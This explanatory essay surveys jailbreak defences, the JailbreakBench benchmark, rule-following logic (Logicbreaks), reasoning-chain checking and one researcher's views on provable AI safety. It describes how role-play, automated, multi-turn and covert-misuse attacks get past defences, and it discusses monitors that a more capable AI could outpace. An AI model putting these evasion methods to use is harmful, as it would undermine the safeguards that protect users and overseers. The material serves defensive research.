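| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Semantic smoothing beats SmoothLLM on every measure here, most clearly on ordinary instructions, where SmoothLLM cut the model's accuracy by almost half. Choosing rewrites at random instead of with the trained network raised PAIR's success rate against semantic smoothing from 22% to 42%. SmoothLLM did worse against GCG here than in the original paper, which used a larger Vicuna. None of the three defences stopped AutoDAN-Turbo reliably.

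### The August 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these defences on attacks that work through meaning. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, many of them role-plays, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six recent open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded in 13.33% of attempts without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM.

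Attacks succeeded 91 times in 600 attempts with SmoothLLM and 80 times in 600 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The audit is therefore good evidence that SmoothLLM didn't help, but weak evidence that it made things worse on average. Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, so only Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 had room to improve. With SmoothLLM, the success rate fell from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1, which could also be chance, and rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4.

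Pratap and colleagues treat the Phi-4 result as real harm, and suggest the typos disturb the wording the model had learned to refuse. By their test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But they compared 30 model-defence pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong on average.

Semantic smoothing did no better, with an average success rate of 16.00%. Pratap and colleagues are only partly right to argue that a rewrite that preserves meaning must also preserve an attack that works through meaning. The defence needs a rewrite that keeps the harmful request but drops the cover story, so that the model receives a request it has been trained to refuse. A summary can do this, but a faithful paraphrase of a role-play keeps the cover story as well as the request.

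The prompts may also explain why the audit's results look so much worse than the table's. An automated search can find prompts that only just work, which almost any change would break, while a prompt that people keep sharing has probably worked many times already.

The audit ran its models on a local machine with no other protection. Pratap and colleagues point out that companies that serve models online use moderation and abuse detection as well as training the models to refuse. An attacker on those services has to get past more than a single input defence.

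### Making success rates comparable

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix a problem that affects all these figures. Researchers had calculated costs and success rates in different ways, and many had withheld their prompts or code, or tested commercial models that kept changing. Two papers could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack and both be correct.

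The choice of judge alone can change the reported success rate. Chao and colleagues asked three experts to label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority verdict. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases wrongly counted 64.2% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks. If 50 of 100 responses were real jailbreaks, the first judge would give a success rate of about 78% and the second about 24%.

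Robey and colleagues used the refusal-phrase method in their GCG tests. It mostly errs by overcounting jailbreaks, so it probably didn't make SmoothLLM look more effective than it was.

JailbreakBench standardises the parts of a test that used to vary. It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 55 of them new, and 100 harmless requests on the same topics to show whether a defence refuses too much. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The benchmark also specifies the threat model, system prompts and scoring. Its judge is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model whose verdicts matched the experts' on 90.7% of the examples.

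Researchers submit their prompts, the responses and the number of queries to a public archive, so others can check a result or test a new defence on the same attacks. But with only 100 requests, a gap of a few percentage points between two defences may be due to chance.

AI companies adopted both tools early. According to Wong's CV, Meta used PAIR in developing Llama 3, Anthropic used it to test Claude models in its *Sleeper Agents* research, and Google used JailbreakBench to red-team Gemini 1.5. Chao and colleagues also name the Gemini 1.5 team among the benchmark's first users.

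The archived prompts are probably of little use for ranking current models. They come from attacks on models from 2023 and 2024, and in the audit four of six recent models refused all 100 public prompts. The requests and the judge can still be used with newer attacks, but JailbreakBench defines a jailbreak as one prompt and the response to it. When Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four turns of conversation, success rates on the same six models ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%, even with a monitor checking each turn. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, though it had refused all the single-prompt attacks.

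## How far does Wong think guarantees can support AI safety?

Wong's public remarks on this question are brief and appear in a research statement, two short profiles and the abstract of a talk. The research statement, from late 2021 or soon after, is the earliest and most confident. In it, Wong describes provable defences as a way to "bypass this arms race" between attackers and defenders.

Even there, proof is only one part of what Wong calls a reliability stack. Developers first debug a system to find its faults, then specify the behaviour they want, verify whether the system has it, and train the system to be more robust. Wong wants them to repeat this cycle, with experts in medicine or science helping to write the specifications. A verifier can check only what someone has specified, and Wong writes that people know a system is reliable only along the axes they have measured. With his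 learned perturbation sets, he tried to cover changes that nobody could specify by hand.

In a 2022 Penn Engineering profile, Wong said it was only a matter of time before a "perfect storm" caused a catastrophic accident with a deployed AI system. The profile gives fairly ordinary examples of harm, such as a self-driving car crash or a discriminatory algorithm.

He describes a much larger danger in his undated Future of Life Institute profile, which he wrote after joining Penn. He argues that the pursuit of efficiency gives people a strong incentive to reduce or remove human oversight, and that AI systems may soon outpace both manual supervision and "empirical validation", which could lead to large-scale catastrophe. He concludes that any lasting safety mechanism must assume the AI system is highly capable, perhaps more capable than its human overseers or any system monitoring it. He also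 wants control methods that don't depend on flaws or gaps in the system's knowledge. A monitor that works only because the model lacks information about it would not meet this standard.

Wong doesn't claim in the profile that proofs will meet the standard. He asks which safety problems anyone can solve against such an adversary, and one kind of answer would be a proof that a problem has no solution. Wong (2025) covered both guarantees and impossibility results in *Provable vs Impossible Trust*, a September talk at Penn whose topics included certified reasoning and the impossibility of monitoring "stateless attackers".

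His image certificates already meet part of the standard because they hold no matter how capable the attacker is, but only within their perturbation sets. His group's later work on language models covers behaviour closer to what people care about, but its guarantees are weaker.

### Rule-following as logic

Developers often control a chatbot by writing rules into its prompt. Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024), in *Logicbreaks*, a paper Wong co-wrote, worked out what it means to follow such rules exactly. They used propositional Horn logic, in which every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". Suppose a shop gives its chatbot three rules:

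1. If the customer has a receipt, the purchase is genuine.
2. If the purchase is genuine and the item is unopened, the customer may have a refund.
3. If the customer may have a refund, the customer needs a returns form.

A customer has a receipt and an unopened item. The standard procedure, forward chaining, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the list of known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here it adds the genuine purchase, then the refund, then the form. Write s₀ for the facts at the start and sₜ for the list after step t. A model's reasoning can then have three properties:

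- Monotone: the list never loses a fact, so sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁. A chatbot that forgets the item is unopened breaks this.
- Maximal: if all of a rule's conditions are in sₜ, its conclusion is in sₜ₊₁. A chatbot that knows the purchase is genuine and the item unopened, but doesn't allow the refund, breaks this.
- Sound: every fact in sₜ₊₁ was already in sₜ or is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were in sₜ. A chatbot that grants the refund in the first step, before it has established that the purchase is genuine, breaks this.

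Xue and colleagues proved that a sequence of lists has all three properties exactly when it matches forward chaining, so any failure to follow the rules breaks at least one property. They also proved that a very small, single-layer transformer can carry out each step of forward chaining correctly, up to a maximum prompt length. But they proved that malicious prompts can make this same transformer break each of the three properties. A model can thus have the right weights for following rules and still fail under attack.

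On the group's blog, DebugML, the researchers write that they don't know how to guarantee that training would find those weights.

Xue and colleagues predicted from the theory that a model would ignore a rule if an attack drew its attention elsewhere. They tested this on GPT-2, a small, older language model, after training it to work out what a player can make in the game Minecraft from a list of recipes. When an attack made the model skip a recipe, its attention to that recipe fell sharply. On the longest puzzles, average attention to the skipped recipe in the eighth of the model's twelve layers fell from 0.97 to 0.08. In Llama 3, a much larger model, attention to the ignored rule also fell in almost every layer, although this test used only 15 handwritten prompts.

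The theory also predicts that an attacker can dictate whatever conclusions the model reaches, but the attack that the researchers derived for this failed on small models trained from data. They call the connection between their theory and large language models "only correlational". Attention fell when models broke rules, but this doesn't prove that the fall caused the failure. In his 2025 talk, Wong described the group's work on steering models, which includes InstaBoost, as "inspired" by the theory, which is a weaker claim than having derived a guarantee from it.

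The theory also covers only rules in the prompt, not what a model learned in safety training. It cannot directly express rules containing "all" or "some", so a rule against revealing any customer's address would have to become a separate rule for each customer.

### Certifying a chain of reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and a mistake in one step can spoil every later one. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, including Wong, 2025) presents a way to catch these inherited errors. In the paper's example, a problem gives the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but the model copies the fraction as 3/5. It then makes an algebra mistake, gets 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The last step follows correctly from the one before, so a checker may accept it even though the right answer is 14.

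Their method, ARES, uses a second language model to estimate how likely it is that a set of premises supports a claim. They call this the entailment model. ARES works through the chain as follows:

1. Start with the facts given in the problem as premises.
2. Ask the entailment model for the probability that the current premises support the next step, and record it as that step's score.
3. Add the step to the premises with a probability equal to its score. Otherwise leave it out.
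4. Continue to the end of the chain, repeat the whole process N times, and average the scores for each step.

Suppose a faulty step scores 0.2. The next step scores 0.95 if the faulty step is among the premises and 0.05 if it isn't. Its average score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, so ARES would probably flag it. A checker that assumed all earlier steps were true would score it at 0.95.

You and colleagues proved how many repetitions this takes. For a chain of m steps, all the averages are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

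N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

With ten steps, 265 repetitions are enough to be 90% confident that every score is within 0.1 of the average the same entailment model would give after endless repetitions. But if that model wrongly accepts a false step, more repetitions just make the wrong score more precise. You and colleagues acknowledge that ARES could create false confidence when it keeps missing the same kind of error, and they recommend human oversight in fields such as medicine and law.

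The experiments also suggest that the formal guarantee contributes little to the method's accuracy. When the researchers cut the repetitions from 265 to 17, the guaranteed margin of error grew from 0.1 to 0.4, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1. Yet results barely changed on three of the four benchmarks, though the score on the fourth, PRMBench, fell from 64.0% to 59.5%.

These percentages are macro-F1 scores, which are higher when a checker catches errors without flagging sound steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES averaged 72.1% over the four benchmarks. The next-best method, which judged each step only from the facts given in the problem, averaged about 57%. ARES did best on ClaimTrees, a set of artificial logic puzzles that the researchers built so that one missing rule would invalidate later steps. It scored 90.3%, compared with 62.8% for a language model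 judging the whole chain at once. On puzzles of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or higher while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

ARES had little or no advantage on the two benchmarks made by other researchers. On PRMBench, the model judging the whole chain scored 64.3%, level with ARES. On DeltaBench, ARES scored 70.8%, and a checker that assumed every earlier step was correct scored 69.9%. You and colleagues explain that inherited errors are less common in these datasets and that the labels don't always mark them. With a smaller entailment model, Qwen3-4B, ARES fell to 49.8% on DeltaBench, behind a checker that used only the facts given in the problem.

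ARES also falls short of the standard in Wong's Future of Life Institute profile. It is only as reliable as its entailment model, which might accept false steps written by a more capable system. The benchmarks don't test for this because their mistakes are ordinary or planted, rather than written to deceive the entailment model.

### Explanations that people can check

Wong has also tried to make models' answers easier to inspect. At MIT, he, Shibani Santurkar and Mądry simplified networks so that each decision depended on a few internal features that a person could examine. They ran tests with people to see whether this helped. They also found that language models were still biased after their developers had "de-biased" them. In related work, Wong and colleagues found that some popular explanation tools did no better than random on certain models. This research relied on experiments and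 did not prove that any explanation was right.

At the University of Pennsylvania, Wong returned to proofs. A feature attribution marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's answer. In 2023, Wong, Anton Xue and Rajeev Alur developed certificates that such an attribution is stable, meaning that the answer stays the same when the model sees those parts plus a limited amount of the rest of the input. A 2025 version instead gives the probability that the answer stays the same. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, also from 2023, guarantees that a model's written steps produce its answer by having an ordinary program compute the answer from them. The steps can still misrepresent the question, in which case the program computes the wrong answer.

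The FIX benchmark, by contrast, only tests how well the features in an explanation match those that experts use. Wong's co-authors on it include surgeons and cosmologists. His neurosymbolic work with Mayur Naik, including a system called DOLPHIN, combines neural networks with conventional programs. The program follows its rules exactly, but that does not guarantee that the network gives it correct facts.

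### Objections to relying on proofs

A proof guarantees only what its specification covers, and the specification that researchers have studied most matches real attacks poorly. Li (2025), in *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*, calls robustness within a norm ball a neat "toy" problem and asks researchers to rethink certification for language models. Wong had conceded much of this in his research statement.

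Defenders of formal methods can answer that some useful properties do have exact specifications. Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist who also spoke at Penn's ASSET Center, described methods for building AI agents that provably respect privacy requirements or limits on resource use. He argues that formal methods can give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming. His argument is convincing for a spending limit, which a computer can check. But he also lists "catastrophic risk" among the properties to specify and verify, and that is much harder to define.

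Mathematical answers are another promising case. Because a model's average accuracy guarantees nothing about its answer to a particular question, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025) proposes training models to prove each answer to a separate verification algorithm. The algorithm won't accept a wrong answer from any model. This comes closer to Wong's standard than ARES does, because the guarantee doesn't weaken as the model becomes more capable. But it requires a verifier that someone can write. Multiplication is easy to check, but nobody knows how to write an equally reliable check that an essay is harmless.

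The harder objection for AI safety is that harm has no complete specification. The group's blog post illustrates the difficulty with a rule that the model should refuse if the user is not an administrator and asks about building a bomb. A computer can look up whether someone is an administrator, but the model has to interpret a long role-play to decide whether it amounts to a request for bomb instructions. The logic in *Logicbreaks* applies only after the model has made that decision. A model could follow the rule perfectly and still give the instructions because it didn't recognize the request.

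Developers can avoid part of this problem by restricting what a system can do, which doesn't require defining harm. If an agent has no permission to send email, no prompt can make it send one, as long as the software enforcing the permission works. A proof that this software works would be valuable even if the model remained unpredictable. Such restrictions help least with chatbots, whose text can itself be harmful.

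Even a perfect guarantee for each prompt would leave a gap, because people can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which Wong co-wrote, describes this problem, proposes defences that track a user's requests over time, and reports promising test results. Such defences close the gap in principle, but they come without a proof and depend on knowing which requests belong to the same user.

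The wider effort to guarantee AI safety has also lost a leading advocate. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who had called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", was lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a well-known case for formal guarantees, and ran the British government-funded Safeguarded AI programme. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he has since turned to a different approach based on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. His change of mind is notable given his earlier position, but it doesn't refute the case for guarantees.

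### Adaptive testing

Wong has kept developing tests alongside proofs. In 2025 he, Davis Brown and colleagues wrote a paper on evaluating models adaptively through "task elicitation". A fixed benchmark has the same questions for every model, so it can miss weaknesses its designers didn't anticipate. In an adaptive evaluation, each new question depends on the model's earlier answers. The group had already applied a similar idea to attacks in PAIR, its automated jailbreak method.

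This addresses a problem Wong had raised in his research statement, that a system may look robust only because nobody knew to check for a particular flaw. It may also help tests keep up with new models.

His funding supports both kinds of work. Schmidt Sciences lists his AI2050 fellowship, the 2024 award for work against misuse, under "Assurance". The project aims to develop robust methods, and its description doesn't mention proofs. But the AI2050 programme also helped pay for *Logicbreaks* and the research on reasoning chains.
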